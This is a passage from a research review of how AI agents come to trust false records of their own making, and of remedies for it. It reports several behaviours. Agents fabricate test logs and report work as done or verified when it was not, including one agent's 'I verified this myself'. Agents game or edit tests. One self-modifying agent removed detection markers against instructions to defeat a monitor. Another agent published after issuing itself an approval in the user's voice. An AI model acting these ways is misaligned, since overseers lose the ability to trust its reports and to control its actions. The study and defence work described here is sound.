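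The researchers counted only explicit rejections. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, and moving the step made no clear difference to their final answers. The result is therefore about whether models point out errors, which matters when a user or another agent will read the earlier step. The result may matter less for newer models, since two of the reasoning models rejected 77% and 100% of the wrong steps in their own reasoning.

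Moving a claim into memory does not always make a model sceptical of it. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong memory entry in 3.3% of runs. This rose to 70% with one added sentence instructing the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

### Edited tests, honest mistakes and gaming

An agent that can edit a test can make it pass whether or not the code works. Such a pass is no evidence that the code works (its likelihood ratio is 1), because it results from the agent's own action, like the choice of a box in Ortega and colleagues' example. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "test-oracle tampering" for changing the tests, expected outputs or other files used to decide whether code is correct.

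Editing a test is often legitimate, since tests can be wrong or out of date. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected in tasks that asked for new tests. A narrower search found no case where an agent had marked a test to be skipped, and none where the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. The study confirmed 13 cases where an agent's message claimed more than the hidden tests supported.

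Agents cheat more often when they cannot pass the tests honestly. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by violating it. GPT-5 did so in 54.0% of one set of tasks based on real software issues. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes newer agents on small tasks with both a proper solution and a shortcut. In 12 runs, most of the 14 agent set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. The two papers' tasks differ too much to show how far the models have improved.

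An agent games a test when it knowingly gets a pass that doesn't depend on whether the code is correct, but an honest agent can get such a pass by mistake. Haeri and Ghelichi found that a system that repairs code and tests together can rewrite a correct test to match faulty code. An agent that believes its code is right has reason to think the test is wrong. In both cases, the pass is no evidence that the code works. Better evidence may help the honest agent, but an agent that games tests needs one it cannot edit.

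Test scores alone are often not enough to tell whether an agent gamed its tests or just wrote bad code. *SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming by the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. This gap can appear when a program's features work separately but not together, which may be ordinary bad engineering. It can also appear when a program uses a lookup table of answers to the visible tests, which an agent is unlikely to write by accident.

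Agents that game their scores do not always hide it. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports four incidents in which research agents gamed their scores, and in two of them the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before the operator found it. By contrast, an agent that forges a test log hides that the test never passed.

In everyday coding sessions, many false reports are based on checks that the agent did run but read too much into. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that agents had written about their work. In 37.2% of them, at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went beyond what they supported. They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated what the work had achieved.

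In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was of an older version, which would have been healthy whether or not the fix worked. Both cases can be explained without an intent to deceive, although records of what an agent did cannot rule it out.

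### What outside feedback adds

An agent can catch a slip by rereading its work, but rereading adds no new information, so it cannot supply a rule that the agent never received. Running the code does add information, because the result depends on what the program does, not on what the agent believes about it. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules, however confident the agent is.

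Haeri and Ghelichi compared the two kinds of self-checking on their eight main tasks. The table shows how often the final code was correct.

| Model that wrote the code | First draft | After rereading and revising | After running edge-case tests and repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 25% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 54% | 62% |

The tester had only the original request and no extra information about the rules, so the gain must have come from reading the request separately, with an instruction to look for edge cases, and from running the code. The approach also worked when a single model, GPT-5.3-codex, wrote the code, the tests and the repairs. Its success rate on 12 tasks rose from 50% to 72%.

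If an agent misreads a task, running its code cannot correct the mistake when the expected results come from the same misreading. The agent needs information from someone who knows what the code should do, though it may not need much. In another part of the BOBA study, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, and gave them one chance to repair the work before the next request. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests with this message, compared with 8% to 30% at the next step without it. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help, so a second look alone does not explain the gain.

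More specific feedback helped more. A single message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. Occasional false alarms did little damage, since correct work still passed after about 98% of attempted repairs. But some repairs broke other parts of the code, and the share of chains with a newly broken test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Even with the message, 26% to 55% of chains ended incomplete, depending on the model.

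## Reported cases of agents confirming their own errors

Sometimes an agent doesn't edit a test but skips it and writes the result itself, which leaves no test for anyone else to run. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe agents that mistook text they had written for a test result, a fact about the world or an instruction from the user. Nobody planted these errors, so the reports are a useful check on the experiments.

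Reported cases vary in how far an outsider can check them. A case counts here as logged if somebody has published part of the record, such as a transcript, a program's output or a screenshot, and as described if the people who built or ran the agent say what happened without showing it. An agent's account of its own failure is the weakest evidence, because the agent may invent the explanation just as it invented the error.

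### Reports of work that never happened

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI built with Jeff Clune's lab at UBC, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program and tries out each new version on coding problems. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) includes an output in which the agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, claimed to have run tests without calling any tool. It had written both the command and the result as ordinary text, inventing six passing tests of how the web framework Django connects to a database and a running time of 0.001 seconds. The agent explained why the tests would run that fast, then declared the problem fixed.

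Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that test logs the agent had made up became part of its context, so it later believed its changes had passed. Such a log was equally likely to appear whether or not the changes worked, so, like a pass from an edited test, it was no evidence that they did. The researchers saw the agent make up logs when the context was very long and full of earlier tool calls, which may have made another tool-call record the most likely text for the model to write next.

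To detect faked tool calls, the researchers had the program attach special markers to every real call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a call. The researchers then had the system modify itself to fix the problem, and scored each new version from 0 to 2 on three tasks. One version scored 1.67 using legitimate methods, such as deleting invented tool use from the text. Another scored 2 by removing the markers, against instructions, so the detector could no longer identify faked calls. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, but not the code that wrote the markers. They do not report the consequences of the false passes.

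In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic prints excerpts from a session of more than 1,400 turns in which a user asked the model to watch a group of proposed code changes and fix any failures in their automatic checks. The model's updates repeatedly said it was watching, but at various points it had not started a helper agent, the helper had already exited, or the helper was reading the wrong source. After finding several failures unaided, the user asked whether the model was really watching. The model admitted that it was not and wrote, "I kept saying 'running' in the recaps".

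Much earlier, the model had also explained that it was assuming that a helper it had started was still working. These helpers stopped after one exchange, so starting one was not evidence of continued monitoring. After an earlier correction, the model had saved a rule about proper monitoring, which it then broke several times. The excerpts don't show whether the model believed its earlier updates or repeated a stock phrase without checking. In either case, it had an accurate note available and didn't act on it.

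In another session from the same card, a researcher wanted to know which model had produced the answers in a dataset. Opus 4.8 had filled in a "model" column with Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researcher asked how it knew, it initially handled the question well, tracing the entry to a single line in a colleague's description of the data rather than citing its own column as proof. It then sent a sub-agent to check the original run. The sub-agent reported that it could not confirm anything, but guessed that the answer was Opus 4.7.

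Opus 4.8 checked a few side details, dropped the caveat and told the researcher that the answer was Opus 4.7, adding "I verified this myself". The colleague who had made the dataset supplied the right answer, Haiku 4.5. The investigation had replaced a correct but poorly supported answer with a wrong one presented as verified. Opus 4.8 had turned a guess into a stated fact in one step, as Kwon's memory products did with the rumours about Alice.

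### False facts that outlive their origin

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game *Pokémon Blue* as an agent. Every 100 turns the program replaced the record of the agent's actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of goals. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, an item the original game does not contain. The agent repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over.

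The report uses the term "context poisoning" for false information that has spread through an agent's goals and summaries. This can take a very long time to undo. The agent could then fixate on impossible goals and keep repeating a false statement that contradicted common sense. In one example, it planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard would move.

In Google's set-up, another copy of Gemini acted as a critic. Every 25 turns, it read the same context as the agent and tried to point out invented facts. According to the report, the critic caused some of the agent's fixations. This is not very surprising, because the critic saw no more of the game than the agent did and had learned about the remakes in the same training. By the no-minting principle, its agreement with the agent could add little evidence.

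The tea error is weaker evidence of self-confirmation than it first appears. It came from training, and the report does not include the summaries, so the model may have recalled the tea anew each time instead of reading about it in its notes. In a second run, the model was instructed to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew. It avoided several errors of this kind, which suggests that training was at least part of the cause. Google adds that the instruction may have deprived the model of some useful knowledge.

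A false fact has more ways to return when several agents share a project. In the AI Village, run by AI Digest, agents talk in a group chat and each keep their own memories. In 2025, four of them were planning a party for a story they had written. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as a request to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

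All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list's contents, while people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. At two hours a day each, the agents spent up to 32 hours on the search.

By then the list appeared in the chat, in the agents' memories and in the name of a file, and all of these came from one invention by o3. The agents held a closely related belief, that the sign-up form had received responses and lost them. AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, reproduces a message in which an operator told them this was false. He thought one of them had made it up and "then you all recorded it to your memory". According to the timeline, o3 also reported checksums (short codes computed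 from a file's contents) for files that were not there. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that part of the timeline, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

An invented memory doesn't always make things worse. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. On 31 March the agent invented a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

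The agent's notes then described a meeting with security in which it learned that someone had modified it to think it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. The agent gave staff this explanation and went back to selling snacks. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. Its account also doesn't show whether the agent reread the note before talking to staff, so the agent may have relied on the note or told the same story twice. Staff could reject the story because they knew what security had done, but the agent in a later session with only the notes could not have.

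Anthropic later gave the shopkeeper a manager, which ran on the same model. In one overnight exchange printed in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the manager celebrated a rise from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline" on four continents, and the shopkeeper called this the pinnacle of achievement. The manager also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic attributes the two agents' shared blind spots to their common model. It does not say whether either agent made a business decision based on the inflated figures.

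### The agent's own words as the user's order

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have reported since early 2026 that it sometimes confuses its own words with the user's, even though the markers between turns should prevent this.

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking an agent for a preview of a draft article and a list of its five worst errors. The agent found five typos. It then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent insisted that Dwyer had written the message. It then fixed the typos and republished the article, so the damage was slight.

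A misattributed order makes an agent too confident, as a misattributed fact does, and also leads it to think it has permission to act. If Dwyer had written those words, they would have been excellent evidence that the typos were deliberate, and they would have authorised the agent to publish. Because the agent wrote them itself, they provided neither evidence nor authorisation.

Other users have also reported agents acting on messages they wrote themselves in the user's voice. On the forum LessWrong, Young describes Claude Code, with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, sending itself messages that began with "Human:" while it monitored training runs on its own, then changing its monitoring as they directed. Another user replied with an excerpt in which the agent offered to save some work, accepted its own offer in the user's voice and opened a file. The user stopped it and said the message wasn't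 theirs, and this time the agent disregarded the message immediately. One commenter worried that an agent could use an imagined user to excuse itself from a failing test, though none of the examples shows that.

Whether the model is at fault is still in dispute. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) argued that the software around the model was labelling the model's text as the user's. Readers then described similar mix-ups in other products, including ChatGPT's website, and the problem seemed to occur when a conversation had nearly filled the context. The model misjudged its input if it wrote the user's turn itself and then obeyed it, but it had good reason to believe a wrong label attached by the software. A screenshot looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require the exact text that the software sent to the model.

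### When the agent tells the story

The agent Boucle is the clearest example of the loop, but also the hardest to verify. Every 15 minutes it reads a file about its current state, does some work and writes a new summary. Boucle reports in *How My AI Agent's Memory Created an Optimism Feedback Loop* that after about 100 rounds, the file listed 99.8% recall accuracy for its memory system, 94.3% uptime and an 89% rate of recovery without help. Nobody had measured any of these. In each round, Boucle had taken the figures in the previous summary as facts and copied them into the new one. The file also estimated potential revenue of €8,500 to €17,000 a month, but actual revenue was zero. Another language model found the invented figures when it read the full history.

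The post opens in the voice of a person who runs Boucle, but the agent itself probably wrote this account of how it came to misreport itself. Boucle's *Devlog of an autonomous agent* says that the agent writes everything on its blog and a human named Thomas reviews it, and in Boucle's *217 Loops Later* the agent calls itself both subject and author. The explanation that "seems to work well" grew by stages into "99.8% accuracy" is plausible, but the post shows only the state file before and after the repair, so the number could equally have appeared all at once.

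Another agent that publishes essays, astral100, has retold the story with different details. It writes that the 94.3% uptime was real and that logs could confirm it, whereas the original post includes that figure among the invented ones. It also writes that three models found the problem, while the original mentions one. It offers no evidence of its own.

An admission of error is more useful when it includes something a person can check. *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, by therealjhuber, describes a session in which Claude reported an attack hidden in some files and asked how to proceed. The user chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real. Claude replied that it had invented the attack and that a search of the files had found no match. The user again had only Claude's word for this, but anyone with the files could repeat the search.

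### Why cases do not give a rate

These reports tend to document the false text better than its effect on the agent.

| Case | Evidence that the agent produced the false text | Evidence that it later relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented test log | Logged | Described by the developer |
| Monitoring that wasn't running | Logged | Partly logged, with the reason told by the agent |
| Tea in *Pokémon Blue* | Described by the developer | Described, but training may explain it |
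| List of 93 contacts | Described by the operator, partly logged | Described by the operator |
| Meeting with security | Described by the developer | Not shown |
| "Please deploy" | Logged by a user | Logged by a user |
| Boucle's performance figures | Told by the agent | Told by the agent |

These cases show that agents produce and act on false records without an experimenter's help, but not how often. Suppose people run a million agent sessions. A failure rate of one in ten thousand would produce 100 cases, and a rate of one in a hundred would produce 10,000. Either number is enough to supply half a dozen published reports, so the reports do little to show which rate is closer to the truth.

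Anthropic's system card comes closest to giving a denominator for how often this happens. Its examples came from problems that people flagged by hand in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. Two of those sessions are described here, so the rate in that sample is at least about 0.04%. It could be far higher, because nobody searched every session for the same fault.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. People caught these errors because they had another way to know the truth. Dwyer knew what they had typed, the security team knew there had been no meeting, and anyone can look up what the guard wants. Nobody would have reason to report a note with the wrong request limit for some private service. Reported cases therefore lean towards errors that are absurd or easy to check, and less visible errors may be more common or more harmful.

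How much weight a single case deserves also depends on its setting. For any striking transcript from its own audits, Anthropic recommends asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use. The coding cases easily meet that test, since people were using the agents for ordinary work. The shop and the AI Village were public or semi-public experiments in which people sometimes tried to confuse the agents, although nobody seems to have prompted the invented list or the invented meeting.

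Nearly all of these cases lack a comparison. Experiments on stored errors can delete a false note and run the task again, but nobody has rerun the search for the contact list with clean memories. Anthropic came closer to a comparison after a model went beyond its test environment, an incident covered in Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. Separate copies of the model recognised most of the evidence that the systems were real, while the model in the original run had recognised almost none.

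Most of these agents ran on models that are now well behind the frontier, and they had cruder memory. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* observes that agents often catch such mistakes within a session by going back to their action logs, but that after enough summaries only the conclusion is left. OpenAI has since changed this in Codex, where GPT-6 Astra keeps notes from one context to the next and can search earlier contexts, including for test results the notes left out. An agent with that record could look for the tool call behind a test that supposedly passed and find none. It would still have to decide to look, and Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to do so when it was supposed to be watching the code changes.

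## What makes agents discount unreliable inputs

The simplest way to get an agent to check its records and inputs is to tell it to. Other remedies supply something the agent lacks, such as a label on a source, a second source to compare it with, or a filter that keeps bad notes out of memory. Developers can also try to change the agent itself through training.

A remedy is worth having if it lowers the agent's trust in wrong inputs by more than it lowers trust in right ones. Each remedy therefore has to be tested on both kinds of input, since an agent that rejected everything would never adopt a wrong value but would be useless.

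### Reminders

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models and repeated their search, sub-agent and arithmetic tests.

- "Compare" told the agent to find the claim its answer depended on, and to compare the tool return with what it already knew and with the constraints of the task.
- "Verify" told the agent to respond to a conflict with one more call, different in substance from the first, that looked for independent counterevidence.
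- "Disclose" told the agent to give the user the competing claims and the basis for each.

| Instruction | Search: wrong values adopted | Search: accuracy with correct results | Sub-agent: false claims adopted | Sub-agent: accuracy with correct reports | Arithmetic: wrong values adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% |
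| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% |

When the code executor worked properly, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher under every instruction.

The search columns overstate the gains because the instructions also changed how often agents received an altered result. On questions where an agent received an altered result both with and without the instruction, Compare lowered adoption by 5.3 percentage points and Verify by 4.0.

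In search, almost all of the drop in accuracy under the Compare instruction came from Qwen3-30B. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than a point each. With the instruction, Qwen3-30B received an altered result on only 204 of 418 questions (49%), compared with about 90% without it. The instruction probably led it to answer from memory instead of searching, and it answers only 42% of these questions correctly from memory.

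Comparing gives the agent no new information, so it should help most where the agent already knows the answer. In search, adoption fell from 72.6% to 60.0% for facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% for facts that change often. Adoption of false claims about the nineteenth-century novels fell from 33.0% to 11.4%, but accuracy with correct reports also fell, from 60.0% to 49.5%. The models relied more on what they remembered of the novels, whether or not the sub-agent was right.

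The Verify instruction barely reduced accuracy, and these tests probably understate its benefit. Further calls to the altered tools mostly repeated the error, so even an agent that followed the instruction perfectly could seldom find independent evidence. But on the real web, a second search often reaches a page with different errors.

The adoption rate may also understate the benefit of the Disclose instruction, since an answer that gives the wrong value with a clear warning still counts as adoption. But the instruction did harm in at least one case, raising Muse Glimmer's adoption of the sub-agent's false claims from 49.9% to 61.5%.

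In a similar test, Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to make up values. Across all faults, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, while correct answers fell only from 45.6% to 44.9%. Most of the improvement came from obvious faults, because a reminder can make an agent more honest about a fault it has noticed but doesn't help it notice one. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission to read a file, but went from 38% to 40% when a tool silently returned only part of the data.

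### Labels

A label could help more than a reminder because it can give the agent information about a particular source. Yang and colleagues labeled altered search results with either a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or a reliability rating, and instructed the six models to take the label into account.

The models relied only slightly less on results labelled as less reliable. They adopted 70.3% of wrong values labelled "Low" and 74.9% of those labelled "High". With numerical ratings, they adopted 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10, 71.8% at 0.50 and 73.7% at 0.95. They treated the highest and lowest of these ratings almost alike, although a source that is right 95% of the time deserves far more weight than one that is right 10% of the time. Of the four source names, only X clearly lowered adoption, by 3.0 percentage points on matched questions. When the prompt did not mention the labels,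 none of them had a clear effect. The researchers labelled only altered results, so the experiment does not show how a mistaken "Low" label would affect the models' use of a correct result.

Kwon tested the agent that controls access to files, giving it a saved note as its only information about Alice's access level. The note was false in one set of runs and correct in another. Kwon presented it as a plain statement, with a passive tag saying it was recorded earlier and not reconciled, or with an active instruction not to trust it and to escalate any decision that depended on it.

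| Model | False note: wrong grants, plain | False note: wrong grants, tag | False note: wrong grants, instruction | Correct note: needless escalations, tag | Correct note: needless escalations, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
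| Qwen2.5-72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Kwon's conclusion that agents ignore the passive tag fits GPT-4o-mini and Qwen when the note was false, but not the two Claude models, which clearly responded to the tag. Responding to it also led them to escalate 42% and 74% of requests that a correct note should have settled.

Kwon put the same tag on correct and false notes, so the tag had a likelihood ratio of 1 and could not help an agent tell them apart. An agent that heeds such a tag can only become more cautious about correct and false notes alike, so no model could have avoided this trade-off by reasoning better.

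Under the active instruction, the extreme case, all five models stopped granting access wrongly, but they also escalated every request to a person, even when the note was correct. This is safe, but the agent then does no work. The models were obeying the instruction, which told them to escalate whenever a decision depended on the note, and the note was the only basis for any decision.

Agents discounted a claim more reliably when the doubt was part of the claim itself. Kwon's "recorded but never verified" note, for example, almost never led to a wrong grant. The same kind of doubt in a tag beside an unqualified statement often had no effect. The wordings differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that it is better to include doubt when writing a note than to add a warning later.

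Chen and colleagues tested whether labeling each record with its origin keeps agents from mistaking their own notes for evidence. In growing stores of records that started mostly true, the labels did no harm. In stores that started 90% false, they did not reliably reduce copying or the number of runs that ended mostly false. The labels changed the outcome only when they correlated with truth. The researchers had predicted that the effect would rise steadily with that correlation, but it did not in any of the five models.

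Even an ideal reader who ignored the agent's own records would be left with the original ten, nine of which were false. Marking where each record came from prevents double counting, which matters when the original evidence was good and later copies have exaggerated or buried it, but it can't fix a store that started with bad evidence.

### A second source

In these experiments, the remedy that worked most clearly was giving the agent another source to check. Kwon gave the access agent an authoritative directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer, alongside its saved note, which listed her as an admin. All three models tested made every decision correctly, with no wrong grants or needless escalations. They also granted legitimate requests when the two sources agreed.

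This result is due to the directory, since the models also followed it when the note was a flat assertion with no warning. But Kwon made sure the directory was correct. If a real directory were out of date, or if somebody had filled it in from the agent's notes, the agent would have two matching sources and no independent evidence.

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that can correct the agent after a tool fault. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews every later step. When the agent submits an answer, a program checks whether the answer's main values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals. The monitor then judges whether the answer addresses the question. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise.

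| Outcome, all faults | No monitor | Program checks without the final model check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

Most of the gain in correct answers did not depend on the final judgement by a model. An earlier version relied on that judgement alone, asking a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones, so a rejection was weak evidence that the answer was wrong. A program that searches for a number in the tool output is not affected by what sounds right to the agent.

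But these checks compare the answer with what the tools returned, so they catch invented values much better than misleading data. If a tool returns only half of the rows, an agent that adds them up correctly gets a total that agrees with the tool's output. When a tool returned only part of the data, the full monitor lowered fabrication from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the final model check did not lower it. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted because the tool had reported no error to trigger it.

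The monitor also made an average of 6.4 calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The researchers ran tasks with working tools too but don't report monitor results for them, so it is unknown how often the monitor disrupts sound work.

How much a check helps depends on when it happens. Chen and colleagues replaced some of the agent's 150 answers with the true figure, as if the agent had consulted an outside source at those steps. They put these checks at the start, spread them evenly or left them to the end. The store started 90% false, and the table shows the share of runs in which it was mostly false at the end.

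| Number of checks | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Without any checks, the rate was 47%. Forty-five late checks made no difference, while five early ones more than halved it. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, and an accidental repeat of the experiment suggested that a rate could easily shift by one run, about seven points. With 15 checks, the schedules ranked in the same order when the researchers raised the sample to 220 runs per schedule.

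Much of the difference comes from how many false records the store already holds when true ones are added. The store starts with nine false records out of ten. If the agent first adds fifteen true records, the false share drops to 9/25, or 36%. If it first writes 135 false answers, the store holds 144 false records out of 145, and adding fifteen true ones lowers the false share only to 144/160, or 90%. Even if late checks made the last 45 of those 150 added records true, the store would still be 71% false (114/160).

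A late check could still help an agent that can delete false notes, provided that it also deletes the answers it based on them.

### Filters on memory

Another approach is to stop bad notes from entering the memory store. Two recent experiments reach opposite verdicts on it.

Chen and colleagues admitted a new record only if it agreed with most of the records already in the store. When most records were true at the start, this filter helped or made no difference in all five models. When most were false, every model ended with a store about 99.3% false, because the filter rejected corrections. The differences between models also disappeared, since models that would have written true records could no longer save them.

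*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found that a filter reduced errors in every test. A model rates how well the source text supports a proposed note five times, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the filter admits the note if the average is at least 0.7. Half of the proposed notes were correct, and half had a planted error, such as a changed country.

| Test | Model | Correct notes admitted | Wrong notes admitted | Wrong share of admitted notes |
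|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short invented texts | Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Long conversations | Qwen2.5-32B | 58% | 30% | 34.1% |
| Long conversations | Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 16% | 19.0% |
| Conversations about personal facts | Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 54% | 36.7% |
| Conversations about personal facts | Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 44% | 32.1% |

When the text was short and clear, admission was strong evidence that a note was correct. In real conversations, it was much weaker evidence. With Qwen, a correct note was only 1.7 to 1.9 times as likely to be admitted as a wrong one.

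The filter also rejected 42% of the correct notes from long conversations, often because the supporting facts were implicit or scattered over many turns. These rejections did not hurt later answers in the test because the researchers had already put the correct facts into memory, but a real agent would have lost the information. In a separate test on unaltered conversations, the filter lowered the score for later answers, on a 0-to-100 scale, from 27.1 to 26.7 with Qwen and from 23.9 to 20.2 with Llama 4 Scout, the weakest judge of the four models.

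The two filters differ mainly in what they compare a note with. The majority filter compares it with other notes, so it is only as reliable as the notes in the store. ConsistencyGate's main rule compares the note with the text it came from, so it could catch a summary that turns "the limit may be 500" into "the limit is 500", whatever the store contains. If the person who first gave the figure was wrong, the note would still match its source and the rule would miss the error.

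The settings differ too. In the long-conversation tests, ConsistencyGate also searched memory for supporting text. Memory already held the correct version of each fact, so the filter had a good chance of recognising an error. Zhang and Li did not test what happens when the wrong version is stored first. In Chen and colleagues' stores, the agent bases each new answer on earlier records, so those records are the source text. If most of them are false, they support a false answer, and a filter that scores support would probably admit it.

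The two results are therefore compatible. A filter is only as reliable as what it checks notes against. It should work best on notes taken from documents or tool output that the agent can still read, and worst on conclusions the agent drew from its own earlier notes.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the later version of their work on the self-confirmation trap, presents a three-stage method that uses several models to filter lessons instead of factual notes.

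1. Two different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four attempts, the task's rules and the feedback from the environment, and proposes lessons.
3. The first two models review each lesson separately, and the system saves it only if both approve.

In customer-service tasks that included at least one failed attempt, human annotators judged that 5.0% of the saved lessons endorsed an error the agents had made. The share was 22.0% when one model drew lessons from a single attempt of its own, and 11.0% when one model compared four of its own attempts.

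The review stage, which required approval from two reviewers, rejected 88% of the incorrect lessons but also 18% of the correct ones. One reviewer alone would have rejected only 60% to 68% of the incorrect lessons and 10% to 12% of the correct ones. A single reviewer was thus about 2.2 to 2.8 times as likely to approve a correct lesson as an incorrect one, while the two together were nearly 7 times as likely.

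The second vote adds this much only if the reviewers make different mistakes. One reviewer approved 40% of the incorrect lessons and the other approved 32%. If their errors were independent, about 13% of the incorrect lessons would be approved by both, and the actual share was 12%. Two copies of the same model might have approved many of the same incorrect lessons, though Zhu and colleagues' comparison doesn't test that directly.

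The saved lessons also improved later work. On customer-service tasks, the success rate averaged 76.4% without memory, 82.3% with lessons from one model's four attempts and 86.6% with the full method. However, the agent faced the same tasks that had produced the lessons. The full method also drew on three models where the older methods used one, so some of the gain may come from more varied attempts rather than better filtering.

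### Training and steering

Prompts and filters do not change the model itself. Yang and colleagues also trained three open-weight models to resist wrong search results, using four common methods.

- Fine-tuning used 194 successful runs with correct search results.
- Fine-tuning with recovery added 64 runs in which the agent had resisted a wrong result.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 327 pairs of replies to the same wrong result, and trained the model to prefer the reply that resisted it.
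- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers whether the search results were right or wrong.

Each cell in the table gives, in percentage points, the change in accuracy when results are correct, followed by the change in how often the agent adopts wrong ones. A good recipe would leave the first number near zero and make the second strongly negative.

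| Recipe | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning with recovery | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

No training recipe came close, and only DPO lowered adoption of unreliable inputs in all three models without a large loss of accuracy. Its effect on GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma could be due to chance. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate and more likely to adopt unreliable inputs. All the fine-tuning examples came from Qwen3-30B, so the other two models were partly learning to imitate a different model.

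A fifth recipe, which trained a smaller Gemma model on a teacher's judgements of its own answers, was worse. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly.

These experiments used only a few hundred examples per recipe, so they are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with far more. The task also limits what training can do, because the search test altered every relevant result and an agent that did not already know the answer had no way to find it. Training on tasks where the agent can find a sound second source would reward it more for checking, which it can learn, than for remembering.

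Yang and colleagues also tried activation steering, using the difference in internal activity that their probe had detected. They averaged the difference in the model's activity between wrong and correct outputs from the code executor, then added a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it wrote its answer.

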